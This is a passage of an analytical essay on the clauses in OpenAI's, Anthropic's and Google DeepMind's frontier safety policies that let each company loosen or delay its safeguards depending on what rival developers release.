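The most explicit clause is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

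A follower could plausibly trigger this clause, because the test is how dangerous the released system is. Open-weight models are the most likely trigger. If Moonshot AI published a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks, OpenAI could argue that blocking the same requests on its own servers no longer protected anyone. But that argument would cover only abilities the follower's model already had, so a follower six months behind wouldn't justify weaker safeguards on abilities that only OpenAI's newest model has.

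Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Its 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

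That promise requires Anthropic to delay only while it is ahead, so among the companies behind it, only a close rival affects whether it must delay. In September 2026 Anthropic's best released model was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. Anthropic's own leaders therefore had to judge whether the promise applied at all.

Google DeepMind's clause is the broadest. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework says that whether the company adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether organisations across the field adopt similar ones. The clause doesn't specify a level of capability or a particular rival, so a large enough group of careless followers could give the company a reason to hold back less. The company argued that one developer's precautions do society little good if others don't take them. That is true of dangers any developer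 can cause, but when only the most capable system poses a danger, the leader's precautions are most valuable if its followers take none.
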